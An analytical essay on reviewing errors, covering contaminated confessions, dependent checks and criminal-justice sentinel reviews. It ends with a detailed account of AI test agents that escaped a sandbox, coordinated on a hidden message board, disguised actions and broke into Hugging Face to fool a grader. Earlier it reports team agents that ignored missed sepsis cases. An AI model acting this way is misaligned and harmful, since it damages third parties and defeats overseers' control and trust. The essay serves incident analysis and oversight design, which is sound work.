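Police can also influence what a confession contains. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, Garrett (2015) studied 66 people who falsely confessed and were later cleared by DNA tests. Their confessions seemed credible because they contained details that, according to police, only the culprit could have known. Innocent suspects could not have supplied these details on their own, so Garrett concludes that the confessions were contaminated, meaning that the suspects had learned the details from police and repeated them. Jermel Lewis's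 confession to the Lex Street murders was persuasive for a similar reason, since it matched a witness's account.

The false confessions weakened later checks. Courts convicted 19 of the 66 people even though DNA tests had already excluded them. In a 1997 death penalty case, officials who had obtained a false confession refused to run DNA tests. In 16 of the 26 newest cases, people falsely confessed as part of a group whose members implicated one another. Each confession seemed to support the others and encouraged police to pursue more false leads.

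To detect contamination, a reviewer has to know who mentioned each fact first. Police appear to have recorded only one of the 66 interrogations in full. In that one, the suspect could say nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it". Police videotaped the final statement in six of the newer cases, but by then a suspect may have spent hours learning details of the crime. Garrett therefore wants police to record the whole interrogation.

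*Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025* (Garrett, 2026) returns to the problem with more cases. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, which published the report, says its database now contains 455 DNA exonerations, more than 100 of which involved false confessions. In nearly all of the false-confession cases, prosecutors had argued that the confession included details only the culprit could have known. The database covers only people who were convicted, and a vague confession is less likely to lead to a conviction, so these cases don't show that police contaminate nearly every false confession.

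### Why three approvals can be worth little more than one

Checks give less protection when they depend on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that three reviewers examine 1,000 errors, and an error gets through only if all three miss it. The first reviewer misses 10 percent. In one case, the other two work independently and also miss 10 percent each. In the other, they know the first reviewer's verdict and repeat 80 percent of the first reviewer's misses.

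| Invented example | Missed by the first reviewer | Missed by the first two | Missed by all three | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers who know the first verdict | 100 | 80 | 64 | 6.4% |

If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the second and third reviewers are instead influenced by the earlier reviews and each miss 80% of the errors that reach them, 64 in 1,000 get through (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064). The third reviewer then catches only 16 of the 80 errors that the first two missed.

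A manager could easily overlook the problem, because each dependent reviewer might still miss only 10 percent of errors overall. Separate accuracy scores would not show that the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and each file would have three approvals whether or not the reviewers were independent.

Hiding the first verdict would remove only one source of this overlap. Reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary or had the same training can miss the same error even if they never communicate.

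### Fewer checks in teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent could in principle catch another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which mattered more. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

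Each team had a manager and eight coders, who could not message each other. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the large gaps, because the single agent had the same knowledge.

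The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the transcripts of each run for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, argued that it did not need fixing, or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

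Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviors account for 84 percent of it. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but could not assign the behaviors, so this result is a statistical association. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, but hindsight could still have affected its judgments.

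Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Teams did better with one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. With Mythos Preview, this raised the score 79 points above the ordinary team's. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommendation program for which the agents had to balance limiting misinformation against attracting views. Teams scored 3 to 17 points below single agents, and the three behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the average gap, which was not statistically significant. A safety lead alone raised the average score by less than 2 points, while a lead and a specification together raised it by 8.5. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task and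 the largest on sepsis, so a company can't assume that a team that does well on one task will be safe on another.

On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. A safety lead therefore seems worth trying, but the strongest evidence comes from one task and one developer's models.

Srinivasan and colleagues do not compare their agents with detectives, and the two problems differ in one respect. A witness who hears about a confession may give corrupted evidence, whereas an agent that leaves the testing to others gives no evidence. In both cases, counting the people or agents involved would overestimate how many checks took place. For example, eight coders may each report that their part is finished when nobody has run the whole program.

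### What to record about each check

When Srinivasan and colleagues coded the transcripts, they did not count an agent as having tested the program if it had only read another agent's results. An investigator looking for a cascade of errors can apply the same rule to people and agents. For each check, the record should include what the checker examined directly, what they already knew about earlier conclusions, and who supplied that information and when.

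Suppose an AI agent changes a shop's payment software, and the shop then charges some customers twice. The table shows part of a record for this invented incident.

| Check | What the checker already knew | From whom, and when | What the checker examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent runs a test | The shop's request | A shop employee, at 9:00 | Payments with one type of card |
| Reviewing agent approves | "All tests passed" | The coding agent, at 10:05, before the review | The coding agent's summary |
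| Engineer approves | Both agents had approved | The approval page, at 10:20, before the decision | The list of approvals |
| Accountant finds double charges | Nothing about the approvals | Nobody | Bank records |

The first three rows contain only one test, which covered one type of card. The reviewing agent and the engineer relied on the coding agent's report, so their approvals added almost no evidence. Only the accountant checked independently. If the investigator recorded only the names and verdicts, the software would appear to have passed three checks.

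The times matter because the reviewing agent's agreement would have counted for much more if it had run its own tests at 10:00, before it received the summary. The investigator should also list the checks that nobody made, such as a test with other cards, and ask who each person or agent thought was responsible for them.

With AI agents, much of this information can be easier to recover than in a police investigation. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues used, each agent works from its own record of the conversation and gets information about other agents' work only through messages or shared files. With complete logs, an investigator could trace when a false statement first appeared and which agents read it before they gave their approval. The logs will not show what the engineer heard from a colleague over lunch, so the investigator still has to interview people. They also will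 not show whether two agents missed the same error because they run on the same model. To test for that, the investigator could give the original evidence, without the earlier verdicts, to a different model or to a person who has not worked on the case.

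## What keeps agencies from reviewing errors without blame

An investigator can tell which checks were real only if the people involved say what they examined and what they skipped. Police officers and prosecutors have many reasons not to. Two American efforts show what happened when their agencies tried to review errors without blame: a federal program that began with three pilot cities, and a Pennsylvania prosecutors' office's review of its own mistake.

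### The federal pilots and what followed

The National Institute of Justice mainly wanted to test whether cities could complete a sentinel event review, and Milwaukee, Baltimore and Philadelphia each did. Philadelphia's was the Lex Street review. The institute had promised the teams as much anonymity as possible, so Browning and colleagues do not name the events the cities chose or give their findings. Governing, which covers state and local government, mentions a Milwaukee review of a homicide committed by a minor under supervision, but does not say whether it was the pilot. Anonymity probably made it easier for agencies to take part, but it also prevented other cities from learning what Milwaukee and Baltimore had found, although they could still learn how to run a review.

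In 2015 the institute funded a larger trial in Detroit, Indianapolis and Milwaukee, with a target of about 12 reviews per city per year. McGarrell, Hipple and colleagues (2021) describe in *Sentinel Events* how far the cities moved from that plan. The Indianapolis team prepared extensively to review a homicide whose suspect had been under correctional supervision, but cancelled a week before the meeting because a key partner was worried about pending litigation. The team saw no way to prevent another such cancellation, so it switched to reviews within the police department. These led the department to update several policies. One change they pointed to was letting an officer of any rank call off a pursuit, which previously only a supervisor could do.

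The Detroit team discovered that some young defendants had gone through a diversion program several times, although police and prosecutors believed they could do so only once. The team then set up a process for assessing the risk posed by people arrested for gun crimes and guiding decisions about prosecuting them. In Milwaukee, reviewers studied places with repeated violence and the life histories of people involved in it. Their work contributed to a diversion program for women in street prostitution.

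Some of this work was useful, but it had moved away from the original idea of officials reviewing their own errors. The Lex Street team asked how officials had jailed innocent men, while the Detroit process helps officials deal with dangerous defendants. Agencies may find it easier to review other people's violence than their own mistakes.

The National Institute of Justice followed with a national program in 2017, run jointly with the Quattrone Center and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, another Justice Department agency. The Office of Justice Programs put the program's cost at $1.6 million. The institute's director expected it to support about 30 sites, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Director's Corner*, but the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Sentinel Events Initiative* (2019) shows that the program was still recruiting sites a year and a half after its launch. The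 National Institute of Justice's *Sentinel Events Initiative Demonstration Project* gives no count of the sites that joined or the reviews they completed. The institute's staff later helped with at least one more review, which examined a federal reentry program and had participants meet every two weeks for five months.

For now, a city that wants to review its errors cannot count on much federal help. The institute's research plan for such reviews ended in 2021, and it does not intend to publish another. Solomon and Pearl (2026) report in *DOJ Budget in Focus* that Congress cut annual appropriations for the institute and the Bureau of Justice Statistics by 15 percent for fiscal 2026, though it kept $12 million for a program on death penalty litigation and wrongful convictions. The U.S. Department of Justice also plans to merge the institute's parent office into a new Bureau of Justice Grants,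 according to its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The Miami Herald reported that officials intended to start the merger in September.

### How Montgomery County prosecutors misread a laboratory report

The Montgomery County review concerned a single agency and a much smaller error. *Using Root Case Analysis To Study Prosecutorial Error* (Raper, Fleisher and colleagues, 2018) describes the case. A woman whose employer had driven her home from a work gathering woke with injuries and almost no memory of the night. She went to a hospital, where staff tested her blood. She understood from them that the test had found traces of zolpidem, a sedative, and she told a county detective.

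When the detective and a deputy district attorney read the laboratory report, they saw a quantity next to the word "zolpidem" and took it as confirmation that the drug was present. The number was the smallest amount the laboratory could detect, and the test had found no zolpidem. Prosecutors repeated the error to a grand jury, in the criminal complaint and at a preliminary hearing. The error came to light when they sent the report to the defense lawyer, who could not find the result they had described.

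The District Attorney, Risa Ferman, believed other evidence supported most of the charges, but withdrew them because the error had tainted the case. The state Attorney General's office took over and refiled most of them. The employer eventually pleaded no contest to misdemeanor indecent assault. No innocent man was convicted, so Raper and colleagues say the event could count as either an error or a near miss.

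Ferman asked the Quattrone Center for a root cause analysis. The center's team consisted of an anesthesiologist, a surgeon, a transportation accident investigator and a lawyer. They found that the report was in an unfamiliar format and came from a laboratory the office did not normally use, and that the detective already expected a certain result because of the woman's account.

The most interesting cause was the secrecy around the case. The suspect was the local chairman of Ferman's own political party, so to prevent leaks and protect both sides, supervisors told the prosecutor and detective to discuss the case only with certain superiors and not to use email. Colleagues in this office usually caught each other's mistakes by talking over their cases, and the secrecy removed that check from a case that needed it more than most.

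The office made several changes:

- Independent experts must review technical documents before prosecutors use them in court.
- Police need a prosecutor's approval for search warrants and for certain charges in sex offense and homicide cases.
- A new deputy district attorney for professional standards reviews evidence and charging decisions, and studies near misses.
- A new assistant chief in the trials division checks whether the evidence is sufficient and monitors workloads. Prosecutors there averaged more than 200 cases each, and some had more than 400, but the office decided against hiring many more of them.

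These changes go further than retraining, although most add another person to check the work. The mistake would have been much harder to make if the report had printed "none detected", but the office does not control the forms hospital laboratories use.

The review's main weakness was that the team did not hear directly from the prosecutor and detective, whose thinking was described in interviews by Ferman, her first assistant and two senior detectives. The finding of good faith therefore rests largely on the superiors' account, though the defense lawyer also thought the mistake was unintentional. Raper and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews should include the people involved. Ferman also co-wrote the article, which, to her credit, criticizes her office's own instructions.

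### Lawsuits, and evidence that prosecutors cannot keep secret

Ferman could review a recent error partly because only one agency was involved. When several agencies review an error together, each may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Browning and colleagues suggest that legal risk may be the most important procedural question for these reviews. A parole agency, for example, may be liable if someone it released commits a violent crime. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand documents through discovery, and a signed confidentiality agreement may not protect them from a subpoena. Public records laws can also apply once agencies share files.

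Prosecutors have a duty that hospitals don't. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, they must give the defense important evidence that favors the accused. Later decisions extended this to evidence that a prosecution witness is unreliable. If a detective tells reviewers that he gave a suspect details of the crime before the suspect confessed, prosecutors who hear this may have to tell that suspect's lawyer and defendants in other cases where the detective will testify. They can't promise him confidentiality about this, and they shouldn't, since someone may be in prison because of what he said.

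None of these reports covers AI developers, but a private company generally has no such duty to criminal defendants, so it could promise an engineer more confidentiality than a prosecutor can promise a detective. Its customers could still sue it.

### Unions, elections and adversaries in the same room

Police officers also worry about discipline. Indianapolis leaders wanted to hold reviews soon after an event, but scheduling, other internal reviews and pressure from the police union made this difficult. A union has good reason to be wary. Another Supreme Court decision, *Garrity v. New Jersey*, bars prosecutors from using statements against officers who made them under threat of dismissal, but it doesn't protect officers who speak voluntarily at a review.

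Differences in rank can also keep people from speaking up. McGarrell and colleagues found that junior employees hesitated to mention a mistake in front of others if it might embarrass a superior. Some pilot members suggested recruiting front-line staff in pairs so that they could support each other.

Sheriffs and most chief prosecutors in the United States are elected, so opponents can use an admission of error against them in a campaign. One participant at a 2013 meeting of experts, recorded in the National Institute of Justice's *The Sentinel Event Initiative* (2013), described prosecutors as very averse to risk and attentive to how their actions will look in the media. Ferman's mistake was already public, which may have made a review less damaging to her than silence. Raper and colleagues also point out that bringing in outsiders helps politically, because the public is more likely to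 trust their conclusions.

Agencies also have reason to distrust each other, since a prosecutor who reviews a case with a police commander may later have to charge one of the commander's officers. Privacy rules hinder reviews even when everyone is willing. Health and education privacy laws slowed a planned Detroit review of shooting victims, and the pandemic then delayed it further. In Pennsylvania, only law enforcement personnel may examine criminal investigative files, which limits what outside reviewers can see.

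Reviews also take resources, mostly staff time. The three cities in the later trial already held regular meetings on shootings, and McGarrell and colleagues often heard that there was no time for another set. One police official said the proposed review "sounds like some type of sociological analysis". Pilot members disagreed about whether agencies needed extra money or should treat reviews as part of the job.

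Because the reviews are voluntary, any of these worries can keep a witness from taking part. About half of the people the Lex Street team invited did not take part.

### How medicine and aviation protect their reviews

Other fields use laws to address some of these problems. John Hollway, who moderated the Lex Street review, told the National Institute of Justice that medicine and aviation keep discipline separate from their reviews, partly by making the results inadmissible in litigation. These protections differ in how much recourse they leave the people harmed.

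| Protection | What it covers | What the people harmed can still use |
|---|---|---|
| State peer-review laws for hospitals | Records and discussions of committees that review care, with details that vary by state | Medical records, staff testimony about the treatment, and their own experts |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Safety analyses that hospitals prepare for listed patient safety organizations | The original medical records. In criminal cases, a judge can release an analysis under a narrow exception |
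| Federal law on National Transportation Safety Board reports | The Board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages | The published report as a guide, investigators' factual reports, and their testimony about facts |

In medicine, the law mainly protects secrecy. An injured patient can find out what happened during an operation but may never learn why the hospital thinks it happened. The family may have to pay an expert to repeat an analysis the hospital has already done.

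In aviation, anyone can read the Board's report on a crash, including other airlines, but the law restricts how they use it. The family of someone killed in the crash can use the Board's analysis to decide which questions to ask, but cannot show it to a jury as proof. If the Board suspects a crime, it refers the investigation to the FBI and takes a secondary role.

Hollway and Grunwald want safe harbor laws for criminal justice, which would limit how people's statements to a review could be used against them. The aviation version would suit wrongful convictions better than the hospital version, which can keep patients from seeing a hospital's analysis. A prisoner who cannot see a review may lose the chance to prove innocence, which is a more serious loss than a patient's claim for money. Any safe harbor would need an exception for evidence that helps a defendant or prisoner, so it would not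 protect some of the most damaging things a detective could admit.

Even if a state law made an interview confidential, a federal judge could order its disclosure. People whom police have framed often sue under civil rights law in federal court, where federal rules decide which communications stay confidential. A reliable safe harbor would therefore probably require an act of Congress.

Secrecy may not be the best defense against lawsuits. At the 2013 meeting, the physician Gordon Schiff said that claims and lawsuits fell sharply after the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors and apologizing for them. One hospital system's experience doesn't prove that the policy caused the fall, but it suggests that openness doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits.

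### When the error was misconduct

Reviewing errors without blame assumes that people who feel safe will describe honest mistakes. In wrongful convictions, many of the people involved did something worse. The National Registry of Exonerations recorded official misconduct in 72 percent of 2025 exonerations. In most of that year's cases, a review that presumed good faith would probably be wrong about somebody.

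The registry counts some unintentional withholding of evidence as misconduct. It also covers only known wrongful convictions, but those are usually the ones an agency will review. The presumption is easier to defend for near misses, such as the laboratory report.

Assuming good faith can also let reviewers politely avoid asking about misconduct. An officer who fabricated a statement can decline an interview or repeat the lie, and a report that every agency must approve may then describe the lie as a communication problem. The person who was imprisoned may also have no part in the review, as when the Lex Street team did not interview the four men whose case it reviewed.

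The Montgomery County case shows how this can affect a review's conclusions. Raper and colleagues describe no interview with the woman who reported the assault, yet they list her message about the blood test among the contributing causes. The action plan calls for independently verifying victims' statements and rates the potential impact as high. In an interview, she might have pointed out that she was only passing on what she understood from the hospital, and that prosecutors had the actual report.

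Advocates reply that a review does not replace punishment. Raper and colleagues want reviewers to refer intentional or reckless acts to a separate disciplinary process, while prosecutors and civil courts handle their own cases. If a disciplinary hearing establishes that a detective lied, punishing him would not explain why three supervisors believed him, which reviewers can investigate.

This works only if the other track exists in practice, and in criminal justice it is weak. In a 2020 report on its first 2,400 exonerations, the registry found that prosecutors were disciplined in only about 4 percent of the cases in which they committed misconduct, and police in about 19 percent. The Supreme Court has also given prosecutors absolute immunity from lawsuits over their conduct in court, so an exonerated person usually cannot sue the prosecutor who hid evidence. An agency that offers a review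 without blame may therefore give up very little, because it was unlikely to blame anyone.

The tracks are also not fully separate. Raper and colleagues say that a root cause analysis may supply information for a separate performance review, while the National Patient Safety Foundation forbids hospitals to use an analysis this way. A detective who knows that reviewers will refer serious misconduct has a strong reason not to disclose it, but reviewers who promise not to refer it may have to keep quiet about a crime.

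The reply therefore holds only under certain conditions. If there are signs of misconduct, an outside body should investigate it first, or at least secure the original records before the review begins. Reviewers should check whether the people involved acted in good faith. They should also offer the people harmed a real part in the review, such as an interview, a place on the team or a chance to respond to the draft. Browning and colleagues note a principle from medicine that patients sue because hospitals exclude them, not because they were harmed. An agency that fears a lawsuit may therefore make one more likely by excluding the people harmed.

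### Do these reviews reduce errors?

Hospitals have the longest record of root cause analysis, and it is discouraging. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at one academic medical institution. The most common solutions were training, changes to a process and reinforcement of existing policy. Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analysis.

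*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria, classing 8 percent as strong, 44 percent as medium and 48 percent as weak. The teams may have identified the causes correctly, but few of their recommended fixes would have worked without someone remembering to follow them.

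These studies do not show that the method is useless, because it may make events less frequent even if some still recur. The studies that rate the strength of repairs also predict whether a repair will work without measuring whether it did. Even a strong repair can be unsafe. Schiff described a computer system through which doctors ordered medicines. It checked for allergies and drug interactions but also introduced new errors.

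Part of the problem is how hospitals carry out the analyses. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Potential challenges for implementation in correctional facilities* warns that in jails, as in hospitals, many teams will do the analyses incorrectly or leave them unfinished, and will struggle to write a plan for corrective action. Raper and colleagues add that hospitals often treat each analysis separately and miss trends across them.

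There is not yet enough evidence from criminal justice to conclude that these reviews don't work. McGarrell and colleagues observed reviews and interviewed participants, who said the meetings had helped them find problems and work together. But the researchers had helped run the reviews and did not measure whether errors fell. In *Sentinel event reviews*, McGarrell, Hipple and O'Brien (2023) later concluded that the approach was promising but still rare. In Montgomery County, the reforms took effect, but Raper and colleagues acknowledge that no existing measure could fully evaluate them.

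Exonerations are too rare and come too late for prosecutors to balance them against conviction rates, as some have suggested. A county might have none for years, and a mistake made today might take decades to come to light. Counting errors that agencies catch early would be more useful. For example, Montgomery County could measure how often its experts, when they check a technical report, correct a prosecutor's reading of it. It could follow that rate over time and compare it with the rate in a similar county that had not held a review. An early rise in corrections might mean only that people had started looking for errors.

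No single agency sees enough errors to do this well. Hospitals and airlines have national bodies that make sure reviews take place and publish the lessons, but criminal justice has no equivalent. James Doyle, who brought the idea of these reviews to the National Institute of Justice, has proposed justice safety centers to help fill that role. At the 2013 meeting he described a shared platform where local agencies and researchers could read what other places had learned, with no federal requirement to report errors. If agencies contributed only the errors they were comfortable sharing, a center would have much the same problem as the pilots. It would also need the legal protection those agencies lack, and a source of money other than the shrinking federal program.

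## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: who must report and who investigates

Police and prosecutors mostly decide for themselves whether to review an error and what to publish about it. AI developers have had much the same choice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account, as did three outside researchers. It is still unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident.

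### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each task is to produce a working attack on a piece of software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents got around the sandbox's controls, reached the internet and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

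The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Incident leaders remain unaware of the board in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
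| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI closes the route they used and rebuilds the service |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it down |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
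| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own agents | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | |

The companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

OpenAI then stopped all work on the research model's family and locked away the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. By July 25 it had stopped all training on the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

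At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages before July. One saw them in May, and another traced them on June 27. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. The judge's oral order in the Lex Street case was lost in much the same way when the case moved to another judge, though no source compares the two cases.

OpenAI's July repair was also narrow. In terms of Reason's Swiss cheese model, it closed one hole in one layer of defense. Responders blocked the route that agents had used to take control of the service, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. Agents found another route within about a day of the restart and soon built a new board.

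### How OpenAI investigated itself

OpenAI ran the investigation with outside lawyers and experts hired to assist the lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers to try to keep the work confidential in a lawsuit. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

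The investigators had far more evidence than the Lex Street team. They had security logs, the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They also searched millions of training and test runs for similar behavior. Written reasoning may not fully explain a model's actions, but it dates from the time of the decision, whereas the Philadelphia detectives had to recall their reasoning 13 years later.

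OpenAI's account of the technical causes is detailed. Software that the agents could reach from the sandbox had unknown flaws. The monitors that check models' reasoning elsewhere in the company did not run on this test. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for probing the systems around it, which encouraged more of both. Its agents had also learned in training to cooperate, and they did so without permission during the test.

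The best-supported cause is that some tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Exoneration data don't allow this kind of comparison.

OpenAI also tested possible remedies and found that giving the agents the instructions and software from its public products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That result is less reassuring, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review. If the current system has the same improvements, it may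 do worse on a new kind of incident.

### Little about the decisions of staff

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, people investigated an alert, found that it was real and let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain why they thought this was safe, why the team that saw the problem in May did not reach the leaders who needed to know, or who approved the restart on July 7. It acknowledges weaknesses in escalation and says it is still reviewing how staff detected and responded to the warnings. A hospital team following the National Patient Safety Foundation's guidance would have had to ask why each of these decisions and failures happened.

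OpenAI's two documents differ on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report also leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the messages the agents left for each other, though OpenAI quoted some of those messages in its summary.

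The repairs look stronger than the analysis of what staff did. OpenAI is separating its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from each other, which does not depend on anyone remembering a rule. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the June 27 alert as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the breach.

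### Outside researchers with a narrow assignment

The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 of AI use their analysis required. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

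Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents, which could already produce answers by then, were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found each answer. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

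The agreement with OpenAI limited the researchers to seven questions about the agents and to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in May. It excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. After OpenAI's first disclosure, METR had called for investigators to examine how training and deployment produce such behavior, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' account, and it cut some details of how the research model was trained and used.

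Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about "OpenAI's organizational failures". The public therefore has no independent account of what OpenAI's staff did, although it has two accounts of the agents' actions.

The evidence had weaknesses too. The researchers could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had disguised some of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, although all the cases the researchers noticed were small tests. A different model, or a person reading a random sample, could have checked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work.

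The researchers also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of a suspected cause. OpenAI kept the model's weights, so investigators could still run the test later in a better-isolated environment.

### Hugging Face's separate account

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It released a detailed technical timeline on July 28 (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), a month before OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to this 23-page account. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's report, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems.

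Its investigators used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. An organization that expects to investigate an AI incident should therefore have such a model ready.

The two companies shared evidence but did not publish a joint review. A sentinel event review would also have included the vendor of the flawed software and ExploitGym's creators, who had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Participants could then have asked why OpenAI did not respond to the warning by removing those tasks or giving the agents a way to stop.

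### What the laws required

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American and European reporting rules. The table is based on that comparison, except for the Article 73 entry, which comes from the EU's AI Act itself.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
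| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | No, it takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring | 15 days, or less for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and widespread violations | No, its original start date was August 2, 2026 |

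California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

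Developers deliberately look for dangerous behavior in evaluations, so an exclusion for evaluations makes sense while a test stays inside the developer's own systems, but it makes little sense once the agents have broken into another company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers also weakened the bill's hacking provision before passing the bill, so companies must report hacking only when it causes physical harm.

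Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for focusing narrowly on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones, and argues that the reports it requires will give lawmakers the information they need to improve it. But according to Fischer and Presta, no escape by AI agents has clearly met the reporting threshold, so the law may not produce that information. The narrow scope does spare regulators many minor reports, and any broader law would also need a threshold for seriousness.

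A broader law would also have to define when the deadline starts. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. If it had covered this incident, and discovery meant the point when responders traced the June 27 alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 12, while agents were inside Hugging Face. If discovery meant the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on August 4. Under the second definition, a company that was slow to understand its own alerts would have more time to report.

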